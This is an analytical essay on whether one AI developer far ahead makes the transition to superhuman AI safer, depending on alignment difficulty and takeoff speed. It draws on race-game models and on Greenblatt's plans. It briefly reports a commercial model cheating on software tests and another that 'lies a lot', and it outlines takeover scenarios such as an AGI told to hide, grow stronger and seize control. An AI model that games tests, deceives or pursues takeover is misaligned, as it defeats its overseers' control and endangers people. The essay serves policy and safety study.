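# When a single AI leader makes the transition safer: the roles of alignment difficulty and takeoff speed

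## What a lead is, and why difficulty and speed matter

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that exceed human experts at almost all intellectual work, and governments increasingly treat this as a contest between states. Many researchers who study the dangers worry most about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Developers do not yet have a method they can trust to align systems far beyond human ability. If one of them builds such a system anyway, people could lose control of it, perhaps permanently.

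Some people argue that this transition would be safer with a single leader, meaning one developer or state far enough ahead that rivals cannot soon match it. Researchers have debated this idea since at least 2008. Having a single leader is usually called the unipolar case, while in the multipolar case several developers are near the front. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that these are the ends of a spectrum, and a world with a few national AI projects would fall somewhere in the middle. The essay also lists dangers of a single leader that have little to do with alignment, such as the permanent lock-in of one group's values and the chance that frightened rivals strike first. Those dangers matter when deciding whether a single leader is desirable overall, but the safety argument is only that a developer far ahead is less likely to lose control of what it builds.

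### The basic argument

In steps, it runs like this:

1. Whoever builds very powerful AI first stands to gain a great deal, so each developer fears that a rival will overtake it.
2. Safety work costs time or performance. A developer with rivals close behind therefore does less of it than it would do alone.
3. A developer far ahead can stop, do the work, and resume while still in front.
4. So one developer far ahead is safer than several running level.

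Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this as a simple game in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

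Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the top team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth less than *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. The second team therefore has no reason to lower its safety that far as long as *s* − Δ is no larger than *s*(1 − *e*), which rearranges to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. So the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, and still win. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With *e* = 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6.

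Extra teams usually make things worse, because they shrink the expected gap between the top two teams. With *e* = 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an 83% chance of disaster for two teams and 92% for five. But they also found that adding teams lowers the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then skimp on safety, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak.

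The game shows why a lead should help, but it builds in two conditions that real developers aren't guaranteed. Setting *s* to 1 ensures that the AI works, and the gap Δ stays fixed while the leader decides what to do. In practice, the safety work has to be possible in the time the lead provides, and a six-month lead is of little use if the work takes six years. The lead also has to last until the leader has used it. Even if the leader doesn't notice, a rival who steals its model in the second week of a pause ends the lead.

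*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft on technology races between states, cites a long literature documenting that competition leads to greater risk-taking, especially where much of the harm would fall on others. It found no adequate study of how a racer's position, ahead or behind, changes the risks it takes. This leaves a gap in the evidence for step 3, which is a claim about position. A leader must also want to stop and have some idea of how far ahead it is. A developer that overestimates a rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, according to *Information Hazards in AI Races*. But better information does not always reduce the danger. In the game that Armstrong and colleagues built, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

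### Three measures of a lead

"They are six months ahead" can mean at least three things. Suppose two developers, A and B, have both been gaining 2 points a month on a test. A scores 100 today and B scores 88.

- **Calendar lag.** A passed 88 six months ago, so B is six months behind. This is what people normally mean by a lead.
- **Capability gap.** A is 12 points ahead.
- **Catch-up time.** If A stopped today, how long would B need to reach 100?

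The catch-up time depends on how fast B moves from here. At its old pace, B would take six months. If it can hire A's staff and study A's products, it might gain 4 points a month and take three months. But if B has been relying on A's discoveries and A stops publishing, B might gain only 1 point a month and take a year. For a developer considering a pause, the catch-up time matters more than the calendar lag, but it is much harder to observe.

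Slack is the part of a lead that a developer can spend on safety and still stay in front. If B needs three months to catch up, and A wants to still be one month ahead when it resumes work, A has two months of slack.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted safety strategies by how much time they would free. Strong international cooperation might yield ten years, US government action one to three years, and a leading company using up its own lead two to nine months. His estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% in the most cooperative case to 75% if almost nobody makes an effort. These are one researcher's judgements, and they do not isolate the effect of time, because the plans with more time also have more political will behind them.

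A lead is only one source of time, because rivals can also agree to slow down together. AI 2040, a July 2026 report covered in Axios' *First look* (2026), recommends a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China.

### Alignment difficulty as an amount of time

Alignment difficulty here means how much work and time developers need before they can build very capable AI without losing control of it. A developer with a limited lead needs to know how long alignment will take, not just whether it can be solved. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind AI 2040, thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months and probably not in time, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a July 2026 interview with him.

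Nobody knows how long the remaining alignment work will take, so it makes sense to treat difficulty as a range of possible durations, each with a probability. Suppose a developer gives a 20% chance that the work takes less than three months, 40% that it takes between three months and three years, and 40% that it takes longer or never ends. Three months of slack would then have a 20% chance of being enough, and three years would have a 60% chance. An extra month helps only if the work happens to finish in that month, or if partly finished work already gives some protection.

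The estimate of alignment difficulty should also change as new research appears. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas. Its top priorities include continuously assessing alignment difficulty and keeping the option to turn away from rapid development if the evidence is unfavorable. A project that never revised its initial estimate would not know when to use that option.

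The pace of safety work matters as well as the total amount. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarises a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which very slow safety progress favours launching soon, because waiting adds little safety, and only intermediate rates justify longer delays. That result depends on treating delay as harmful, and not everyone weighs that harm the same way.

The alignment tax is the extra time, money or compute that a safe system needs compared with an unsafe one, or the performance it loses. This tax is separate from the difficulty of finding a safe method. A method that takes ten years to discover might have no tax, while one available tomorrow might make every system half as fast. In the plan that *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises, a leader whose solution has a low tax can give it to competitors, who will use it. If the tax is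 high, competitors who are racing hard will decline the solution, and the leader who uses it may fall behind them.

### Speed is not the same as continuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. A fast takeoff lasts weeks to many months, while a gradual one takes years and has many visible intermediate steps.

AI progress can be fast without being sudden. Suppose AI capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every month. After a year it has grown about 4,000-fold, but it has passed through every level on the way. If it doubles every year instead, the same smooth growth takes twelve years. A six-month lead would put the leader 64 times ahead on that measure with monthly doubling, but only about 1.4 times ahead with yearly doubling.

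In Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a commenter named SilentCal wrote that economic growth looks steady from inside the modern economy but would look explosive to a premodern society. How abrupt a process seems depends partly on how quickly the observer can react to it.

Continuity mostly affects how much warning researchers get. When progress is smooth, they can study weaker systems before stronger ones arrive, though this helps little if each system arrives a week after the last. Speed has two opposing effects on the value of a lead. In a fast takeoff, a six-month lead is a huge gap in capability, but it still allows only six months of human research, unless AI systems can do much of the safety work themselves.

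### Decisive strategic advantage

A large enough gap in capability ends the race. Bostrom's 2014 term for this is decisive strategic advantage. His definition, quoted in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, is that an AI has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". People apply the term to states and companies too. The advantage required depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require more power than destruction does.

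Christiano, an alignment researcher who took part in Grace's reading group, agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to such an advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. If change were slower, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He thought governments were more likely to seize the assets of an economically dominant firm than the firm was to seize theirs. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* argues that a fast takeoff isn't necessary, because a modest edge in one crucial field could be enough if attack is easier than defence there. Its example is an AI that outmatches the world's defences against engineered plagues and then rebuilds with drone factories it has bought legally.

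Who holds the advantage matters as much as whether anyone does. A leader whose AI is aligned could use a dominant position to hold off careless rivals. If alignment fails, the AI itself holds that position, and no comparable system exists to check it.

### Handoff

Many current plans aim for a handoff, the point at which developers let AI systems run safety research and the development of their successors. Under these plans, AI systems rather than humans would finish the safety work. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt also includes strategic decisions in the handoff. He recommends handing off to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable ones are harder to align and oversee.

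A developer planning a handoff needs to use part of its lead to make the AI systems trustworthy and leave the rest for those systems to use afterwards, since its rivals will still be there. Greenblatt tentatively guesses that well-prepared systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with about a month of lead. He also expects that developers will not know how much time the systems need and will have to guess how to divide the lead.

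The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, which he co-wrote, works through this for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead. The company pauses once its systems could, if aligned, take over the research, and it uses most of its lead at that point. The roadmap calls itself a very rough draft and does not claim that the lead is enough. It describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome of the plan.

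Whether a lead helps depends on how the time it provides compares with the time alignment work needs, and on how quickly everything else is moving. In the table, alignment is "easy" if developers would finish the work even in a close race. It is "hard but solvable" if the work needs more time than a close race allows, but a long lead could provide enough. It is "unsolvable in time" if no plausible lead would be long enough.

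| | Fast takeoff | Gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | If almost any developer would keep control of its AI, does it matter for safety who arrives first? | What does a single leader add when every developer near the front can afford safe methods? |
| **Hard but solvable** | Can a few months hold enough safety research, if AI systems do much of it? | Will the leader still be ahead when the work that needs the time comes due? |
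| **Unsolvable in time** | Can the leader recognise that the work will not finish, and stop before takeoff runs its course? | Can the leader turn a temporary lead into a lasting halt that rivals also keep? |

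## The view that a lead matters most when alignment is hard but solvable

The case for a single leader looks strongest if a few extra months or years of work would solve alignment. If alignment is easy, developers will solve it even in a close race, and if it needs many decades of work, a few months will hardly matter. *Different senses of alignment by default* calls the scenario in between "tractable alignment". Business as usual would end badly in it, but targeted research, plausible policies and more concern for safety among lab employees could together prevent a catastrophe.

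Kokotajlo holds this view. He thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not on the current schedule. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. *The current bottleneck is political will* quotes a more practical version of the view from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher. Five years ago he thought the problem needed deep new insights. Now he thinks researchers know of about 40 measures, none especially hard, that would probably remove much of the problem. But he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies will have the time or willingness to carry out.

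### The argument as a formula

Let *N* be the number of months of safety work that developers need before they can build very capable AI and keep control of it. Nobody knows *N*, so let *F*(*t*) be the probability that *N* is no more than *t* months. A developer in a close race has *a* months available, and a lead adds *L* more. (Strictly, *L* is slack rather than the whole lead.) The chance of finishing in time rises from *F*(*a*) to *F*(*a* + *L*), so the lead is worth

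*F*(*a* + *L*) − *F*(*a*).

This is the probability that the work takes too long for a developer in a close race but not for one with a lead. The lead makes no difference if *N* is less than *a*, because the developer would have finished anyway, or if *N* is more than *a* + *L*, because the developer runs out of time even with the lead.

In an invented example, a lead raises the available time from 1 month to 9, so *a* = 1 and *L* = 8. *N* has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1. *N* then has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 2.7 of its median. If the median is 4 months, that range is about 1.5 to 11 months.

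| Median of *N* | Chance of success with 1 month | Chance of success with 9 months | Gain from the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 months (three days) | 99% | almost 100% | about 1 point |
| 4 months | 8% | 79% | about 71 points |
| 100 months (over eight years) | almost 0% | 1% | about 1 point |

The gain shrinks as the lead gets longer. For the 4-month problem, the first eight months of lead add 71 percentage points, and another eight would add only 13.

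What counts as "hard but solvable" also depends on how much time is available. Eight extra months would barely help with the 100-month problem, but ten extra years would raise the chance of success to about 58%. A problem that is hopeless for one company with a modest lead might therefore be reasonable to attempt under an international agreement.

The formula simplifies a lot. It treats safety work as all or nothing, though partial work may lower the danger in each later month. It assumes that the leader spends the extra months on safety and makes progress during them, which is an empirical question. It also keeps *N* fixed, although *N* could fall sharply if AI systems take over much of the research.

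### Averaging when the difficulty is unknown

Someone who doesn't know which row of the table is right should average the gains across rows, weighting each by how likely that row is. If each row has a one-third chance of being right, the lead is worth about 24 points.

Someone who thinks the middle case is unlikely might give it 10%, with 50% on the three-day problem and 40% on the 100-month problem. By these estimates, the lead is still worth about 8 points, and about 7 of them come from the middle case. If this person had used only the gain from the most likely case, the three-day problem, they would have valued the lead at 1 point.

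But someone can be unsure how hard alignment is without thinking it is likely to be moderately hard. Suppose a person is certain that alignment will take either about three days or about eight years, and thinks these equally likely. They would put the chance of success at around 50%, and might call alignment "moderately difficult" if asked for a single answer. Yet a lead would raise their estimate of success by less than 1 percentage point, because they give almost no probability to the durations where it would help. A person's overall probability of disaster is therefore a poor guide to how much they should value a lead. It is more useful to ask how that probability would change if developers had another six months, or another five years.

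Much of the argument about slowing down depends on this quantity. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi goes through the objections to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends delaying superintelligence by about a decade. One objection is that alignment is too hard for the plan to work. Zvi thinks the better version of this objection is that "there aren't enough worlds where this turns losses into wins", meaning that *F*(*a* + *L*) − *F*(*a*) is small even when *L* is ten years, and he calls it a strong objection. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose reaction Zvi quotes, doubts that the extra decade would work as planned, because he expects humans working with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers. In his view, *F* stays low as long as developers use anything like modern methods.

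### The same pattern in a race without a clock

A lead can also matter because it lets the leader take more precautions without losing the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, teams give up score for safety, and a leader with a known gap of Δ over the second team can choose a safety level of Δ/*e*, where *e* is enmity. A larger gap therefore makes the winner safer until Δ reaches *e*, when the leader is already taking every precaution.

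In this game, the difficulty of safety depends on µ, the highest capability that a team can have. Full safety always lowers a team's score by one unit. If µ is 20, one unit is small compared with the usual differences between teams. If µ is 0.2, no team can ever be far enough ahead to absorb that loss at high enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets µ as the difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

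We can see where a lead matters in this game by setting *e* to 1 and comparing a narrow leader, ahead by a tenth of the range of capabilities, with a clear leader, ahead by half of it.

| µ | Safety of the narrow leader | Safety of the clear leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (safety is very expensive) | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| 2 | 20% | 100% | 80 points |
| 20 (safety is cheap) | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

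Again, the lead matters most when alignment is moderately difficult. The game doesn't involve time, so this pattern can hold even if alignment isn't a job that takes a certain number of months. But it assumes that a team can always become safer by giving up some of its score. People who think nobody knows how to align very capable AI, no matter what they give up, would reject that assumption.

The teams also have to know about the gap. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team, even one far ahead, chooses the same safety level, µ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams and the maximum is again 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. If each team knows only its own capability, a stronger team takes more care, but its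 actual distance from its nearest rival still doesn't affect its choice.

Reducing enmity has the same effect on the leader's safety as widening the gap. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which developers promise to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI. Losing the race then hurts less because some of the winner's gains go to causes the losers also care about.

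If the winner must donate half, and the other teams regard those donations as 20% as bad as a disaster, enmity in Bova and colleagues' formula is multiplied by (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.56. If enmity was 1, a leader with a gap of 0.3 would raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.54. Without the clause, it would need a gap of 0.54 to be that careful. The clause works only if the winner keeps its promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with very powerful AI may be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

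### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

In his five plans, Greenblatt tries to estimate how much safety real institutions could get from different amounts of time and effort. He orders the plans by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to give up to reduce the risk.

| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with a slow and controlled takeoff |
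| B | The US government secures a lead for focused safety work | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading company uses its own lead | 2 to 9 months, followed by a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute and little support from the institution | No set period |
| E | Almost no dedicated effort, so the priority is to build political will | No set period |

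*The current bottleneck is political will* adds a risk estimate of about 45% for Plan D to his 2025 estimates of 75% for Plan E and 7% for Plan A. It describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures.

These numbers are judgments, and Greenblatt has since revised one of them substantially. His 2026 estimate of the risk under Plan A is about 19%, and only a near-ideal version of the plan would bring it down to the older figure. Going from Plan D to Plan A therefore lowers the risk by about 26 percentage points on his newer figures, compared with 38 on the older ones.

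Moving from Plan E to Plan D removes 30 points, although neither plan relies on a long pause. If his estimate for Plan E hasn't changed, he now expects more benefit from having a few serious people inside each company than from going from there to a ten-year international slowdown. In the formula, effort raises *F*(*a*), the chance of success with no lead, which it can do by shortening the work or by making better use of the time already available.

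So the estimates support a weaker claim than "more lead, less risk". *The current bottleneck is political will* says that political will helps partly in its own right and partly by buying time. (Its author discloses running a think tank that tries to persuade policymakers.) A company that was a year ahead but didn't care about alignment would still be in Plan E. In 2025, Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leadership of AI companies matter most.

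### Racing for a lead can use up the time it was meant to provide

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer already has a lead. The obvious way for a developer without one to gain it is to go faster. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes the safety problem worse. It defines racing as basing decisions about AI mainly on the goal of reaching AGI before anyone else.

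Suppose that racing doubles the speed of development. Developers then replace each generation of AI twice as quickly, so researchers have half as long to study it or use it for safety work, and they have done less of that work by the time any given level of capability arrives. Having a powerful system early doesn't help alignment research much if its successor arrives in half the time, though supporters of racing often argue that the research needs powerful systems and so benefits from having them early.

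The cost is easy to see with the 4-month problem from before. Imagine that, without racing, researchers would have 12 months with systems advanced enough to be useful for the work. Their chance of finishing is about 86%. If their company races, they have 6 months, plus whatever lead it gains:

- With a 3-month lead, they have 9 months in total, and the chance of success falls to 79%.
- With an 8-month lead, they have 14 months, and the chance rises to 89%.
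- If the rival speeds up too and nobody gains a lead, they have only the 6 months, and the chance falls to 66%.

The numbers are invented, but the condition is general. If racing doubles the speed, it has to produce a lead longer than half the time developers would otherwise have had. If *N* is only a few days, the lost months hardly matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly describe racing as a bet that the technical problems are relatively easy.

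They also argue that racing weakens a developer's ability to stop. They borrow a model from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI's capability stays below the level it can handle. Tests can warn the developer that it is about to cross that level, but the warning is useless if competitive pressure makes it continue anyway. Much current safety research consists of such tests. This is a problem for the plan to race now and pause later, because a company that has put speed first for years may have few people left who are willing to use its lead to pause.

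Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, a two-sided race is worth 2 to each, and being left behind is worth 0. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. With these payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. They then lower the value of a two-sided race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone to 3 because building AGI first may not bring a decisive strategic advantage. A country then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, though racing is still the better choice if the rival races.

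If the rival does race, though, the same payoffs still favour racing, by 1 to 0. The paper takes no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. It argues that no rival is certain to, and that racing makes a rival more likely to join in. In 2025 the paper argued that a true race to AGI hadn't started, since governments were investing relatively little and talent still moved between leading labs and countries. Zvi wrote in 2026 that the world was mostly still on the path of a race to superintelligence. If he is right, the question of what to do about a rival that is certain to race needs an answer.

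### When the lead already exists

The best reply to the objection is that someone may already be ahead. The plan in the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that a responsible company has a lead of 1 to 12 months. That company can't recover the time it lost by hurrying, and not using its lead now would waste the one benefit of hurrying. Slowing down to do safety work also isn't racing by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition.

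This reply doesn't justify a second-place developer speeding up or a leader trying to get further ahead. A leader that wants to save its lead for a later stage also has to stay in front until then. If rivals are moving quickly, it has to move quickly too, which brings some of the drawbacks that the objection describes. Under the roadmap, the company accepts those drawbacks and by default pushes on until its AI systems can take over the research, partly because a month of pause should produce more safety work once the systems can do much of it.

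A developer or state could also gain a lead by slowing its rivals down. This adds to *L* without reducing *a*, so the argument about doubled speed doesn't apply, but slowing rivals brings different dangers. In *AI 2040*'s version of Plan B, the United States tries to sabotage other projects to buy time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state afraid of being left behind could respond with sabotage of its own or with missile strikes on data centres.

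Finally, going faster may not produce a lead. If China's progress depends mostly on models and algorithms that leak from American companies, then according to the roadmap, slowing down early is "basically free", because China would slow down as well. An American company that sped up in that situation would also speed up China, and both would have less time for safety.

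## The view that easy alignment makes a single leader unnecessary

Some researchers think alignment is closer to the three-day problem, where eight extra months of lead raised the chance of success by about 1 percentage point. If they are right, almost any serious developer will keep control of its AI, and a lead can improve those odds only slightly.

### Why alignment might be easy

The best-known statement of this view is "AI is easy to control", a 2023 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. They put the risk that AI drives humanity extinct at about 1%. They base much of their argument on a comparison between training an AI and raising a child. Parents can't see inside a child's brain, so they rely on example, reward and punishment, and most people still turn out reasonably well.

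Developers have much better tools. They can read all of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), choose everything it sees, and reset its memory to repeat an experiment. They train it by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's score and then adjusts the weights to improve it. Belrose and Pope argue that this process would tend to remove a secret plan to kill people, because the circuitry behind the plan could improve the score more if it were used for something else.

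They also think models learn human values early, because these values are easy to learn and to connect to decisions. On this view, a model should become aligned before it is capable enough to destroy civilisation. Companies also have a commercial reason to pay for alignment, even if they never think about extinction, because customers want AI that does what they ask.

Supporters of this view can point to more evidence now than in 2023. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) recalls King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and starved. It claims that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually want, which they couldn't do ten years ago. *Alignment is not solved*, by Anthropic alignment researcher Jan Leike, is more cautious and says the problem increasingly looks solvable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes his warning that people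 still have to do the work.

Some people who expect more trouble with alignment accept part of this view. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, says most current language models are pretty well aligned. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says alignment is improving as capability grows, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

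Developers can have access to a model's weights without understanding them. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, points out that it might take decades to explain why a language model wrote "apple" instead of "banana". He also expects the most powerful AI to work more like a brain, which keeps learning as it thinks, so each experiment would change the system under study. People can also keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it, so not every learning process removes hidden aims. Belrose replied that the argument that AI is easy to control doesn't depend on AI resembling today's language models, as long as developers align it by optimising its weights directly.

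The argument from early learning also has a gap, because a model can learn what people value without adopting those values as its goals. Commercial demand rewards AI that seems obedient, and customers can punish only the failures they notice. Leike describes one commercial model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, as prone to cheating on software tests and says another, OpenAI's o3, "lies a lot".

### What a lead adds if alignment is easy

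If the risk is 1%, as Belrose and Pope estimate, a lead can reduce it by at most 1 percentage point. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay comparing a future under one dominant AI with a future containing many, adds that racing matters less if nobody can win outright, because a company that reaches AGI a few months late would then lose some market share but survive.

Easy alignment makes concentrated power more dangerous, because a leader could use obedient AI to replace soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order. Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, argues that AGI which always tries to do what its operators want would also create catastrophic risks, mainly because of the power involved. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* predicts that the fight to run a single leading organisation would favour ruthless people, and that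 such an organisation would put less effort into testing its AI for deception than many competing ones would.

Let *r* be the chance of losing control of AI in a close race, *k* the share of that risk that a single leader would remove, and *c* the chance of permanent tyranny that a single leader would add. If losing control and permanent tyranny are equally bad, a single leader is worth having only when *kr* is greater than *c*.

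Suppose a leader would halve the risk. If *r* is 1%, the leader does more harm than good once *c* exceeds half a percentage point. If *r* is 45%, Greenblatt's estimate for roughly today's conditions, *c* would have to exceed 22.5 points. Two people who fear tyranny equally can therefore differ on whether they want a single leader only because they disagree about alignment.

### Careless developers and malicious owners

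Byrnes thinks a catastrophic AI takeover would be likely even if alignment had an easy technical solution, because some people wouldn't use it. Some would build an AI strongly driven to achieve a result they want, such as victory in a war. Others would think it wrong to create minds that exist only to serve, or would be sure that a catastrophe couldn't happen. A few would welcome AI as the next step in evolution.

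A lead doesn't stop any of these people. If the leader builds a safe AI this year and a careless developer is on course to build an unsafe one next year, the leader still has to prevent the unsafe AI or survive it. Extra months of alignment research wouldn't help much with that, though the leader could use its head start to build defences.

Governments could instead require every developer to use the safe method. If that method barely reduces performance, companies should resist the law less than one that halved their models' performance. But the law wouldn't reach developers who hide, or who work in countries that don't enforce it. Whether the world can tolerate those exceptions depends on how easy it is to defend against a rogue AI. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* compares rogue AIs to criminals, who exist in every society without dominating it. That comparison works if defence is at least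 as easy as attack and most AIs are aligned. If attack is much easier, a single rogue AI might be able to take over. Byrnes leans towards pessimism about this, but he thinks reasonable people can disagree.

Obedient AI is also dangerous if its owner wants to do harm. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that making AI obey its operators wouldn't reduce existential risk enough, and might even increase it. It proposes aligning AI with values that a society has chosen democratically. That would require a shared standard and a way to enforce it, but not one developer being far ahead.

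A single leader reduces the number of owners who might misuse AI, but the outcome then depends on the character of the one who remains. Governments could also require all developers to build models that refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a pathogen. People who can download or steal a model can train it to stop refusing, so the law would also have to cover model releases and security.

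### War and the spread of weapons

A state too powerful to resist might be able to stop wars between other states. The danger is that rivals may attack before it becomes that strong.

One participant in the discussion *Fear of centralized power vs fear of misaligned AGI* expects AIs to avoid most wars even without a dominant power, because both sides would know enough about each other to predict the winner, and the weaker side would concede without fighting. This would prevent wars that start because one side misjudges the other's strength. But a state that expects to win today and lose next year still has a reason to attack now, and rapid AI progress could put many states in that position.

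Agreements could help if each side could check that the other would keep its promises. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that can read each other's code. If each program can verify how the other will respond, they may be able to cooperate when uncertainty would otherwise prevent it. States are unlikely to show rivals the code of their military AI, so this might work only for narrower agreements.

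AI could also enable many more people to make weapons that threaten civilisation. A single leader could keep the most dangerous AI to itself, but it would have to do so indefinitely. For cyberattacks, better defence is a realistic alternative. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* cites seL4, a small operating-system core that gives each component access only to what it needs. Mathematical proofs back up this isolation, and autonomous systems running seL4 withstood attacks in a challenge set by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The essay also argues that the US National Security Agency should tell companies about the flaws it has found in their software.

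Engineered pathogens are a harder problem, because vaccinating a population takes much longer than updating software. Countries could still control laboratories and materials and prepare vaccines without one AI developer being far ahead. Nuclear weapons are an encouraging precedent, since only nine states have them and no state is in charge of the others. But copying a stolen AI model is far easier than obtaining the material for a nuclear bomb.

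### Whether many owners can coexist

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* makes a more general case against having many owners. It assumes that alignment works:

1. The first AGIs follow their owners' orders. This is probably easier to achieve than building AI that pursues the good of humanity, and the owners like power.
2. Takeoff is slow enough that the first owner can't easily stop everyone else. Sabotaging rival projects might fail, or lead to nuclear war.
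3. More and more people therefore come to own AGI that can improve itself.
4. Eventually one of them tells their AGI to hide, grow stronger and take over. Whoever does this first probably wins.

The essay compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each owner does better by attacking, whatever the others do, and a successful attacker faces no retaliation in a later round.

The risk grows quickly with the number of owners. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of attempting a takeover in any year, the chance that at least one tries within ten years is about 5% with five owners and 63% with a hundred.

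These attempts might fail, though. The essay quotes Eli Tyre, who says the argument requires that either attack is easier than defence or greater intelligence is decisive, and that the attacker can prepare secretly or with few resources. Tyre finds these assumptions reasonable. Someone who doubts them might reply that an AI strong enough to defeat all the others would need factories and energy, which its rivals could look for. The essay suggests that the attacker could build underground or far from Earth.

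Critics also point out that nuclear and biological weapons already favour attack, and the world has survived them so far. But the fear of retaliation helps prevent nuclear war, and AGI might let one side win without facing retaliation. AGI could also spread to many more owners than nuclear weapons have.

A longer lead also makes it easier for the leader to conquer its rivals, whether or not it uses any of the time for safety. This follows from a simple model by philosophers working on the "polarity problem", which asks how likely it is that a single AI ends up dominant. Suppose the first AGI needs *A* days to prepare an attack that would permanently disable the second. The second arrives *G* days after the first and needs *D* days to prepare a defence. The attack succeeds if *A* is less than *D* + *G*. If the attack takes 30 days to prepare and the defence takes 20, the second AGI is safe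 when it arrives 5 days after the first, but not when it arrives 60 days after.

In *Fear of centralized power vs fear of misaligned AGI*, one participant expects a balance between a hundred powers to last no more than a few years. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes that a handful of AIs controlled by a few governments could coexist for a time, but not indefinitely. The essay's hope is that the first people to control AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits. A small coalition could do this as well as a single leader, so the argument is stronger for having few owners of AGI than for having only one.

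Competition could also weaken alignment even if no one attacks. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes how AIs that put some of their effort into helping people could lose ground to AIs that put everything into expansion. A single leader could prevent this competition. Laws could also limit it, if governments could still enforce them against the fastest-growing AIs.

### One AI or many

Work on the polarity problem also includes a probability argument for preferring many AIs. Suppose each AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about 10% will be aligned, so people will have some powerful allies. Humanity might then keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

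Whether this is safer depends on how many aligned AIs people need. The table compares one AI with ten, assuming each AI's chance of being aligned is independent of the others.

| Chance that each AI is aligned | Good outcome with one AI | Ten AIs, if one aligned AI is enough | Ten AIs, if half must be aligned | Ten AIs, if all must be aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 0.2% | almost 0% |
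| 90% | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 35% |
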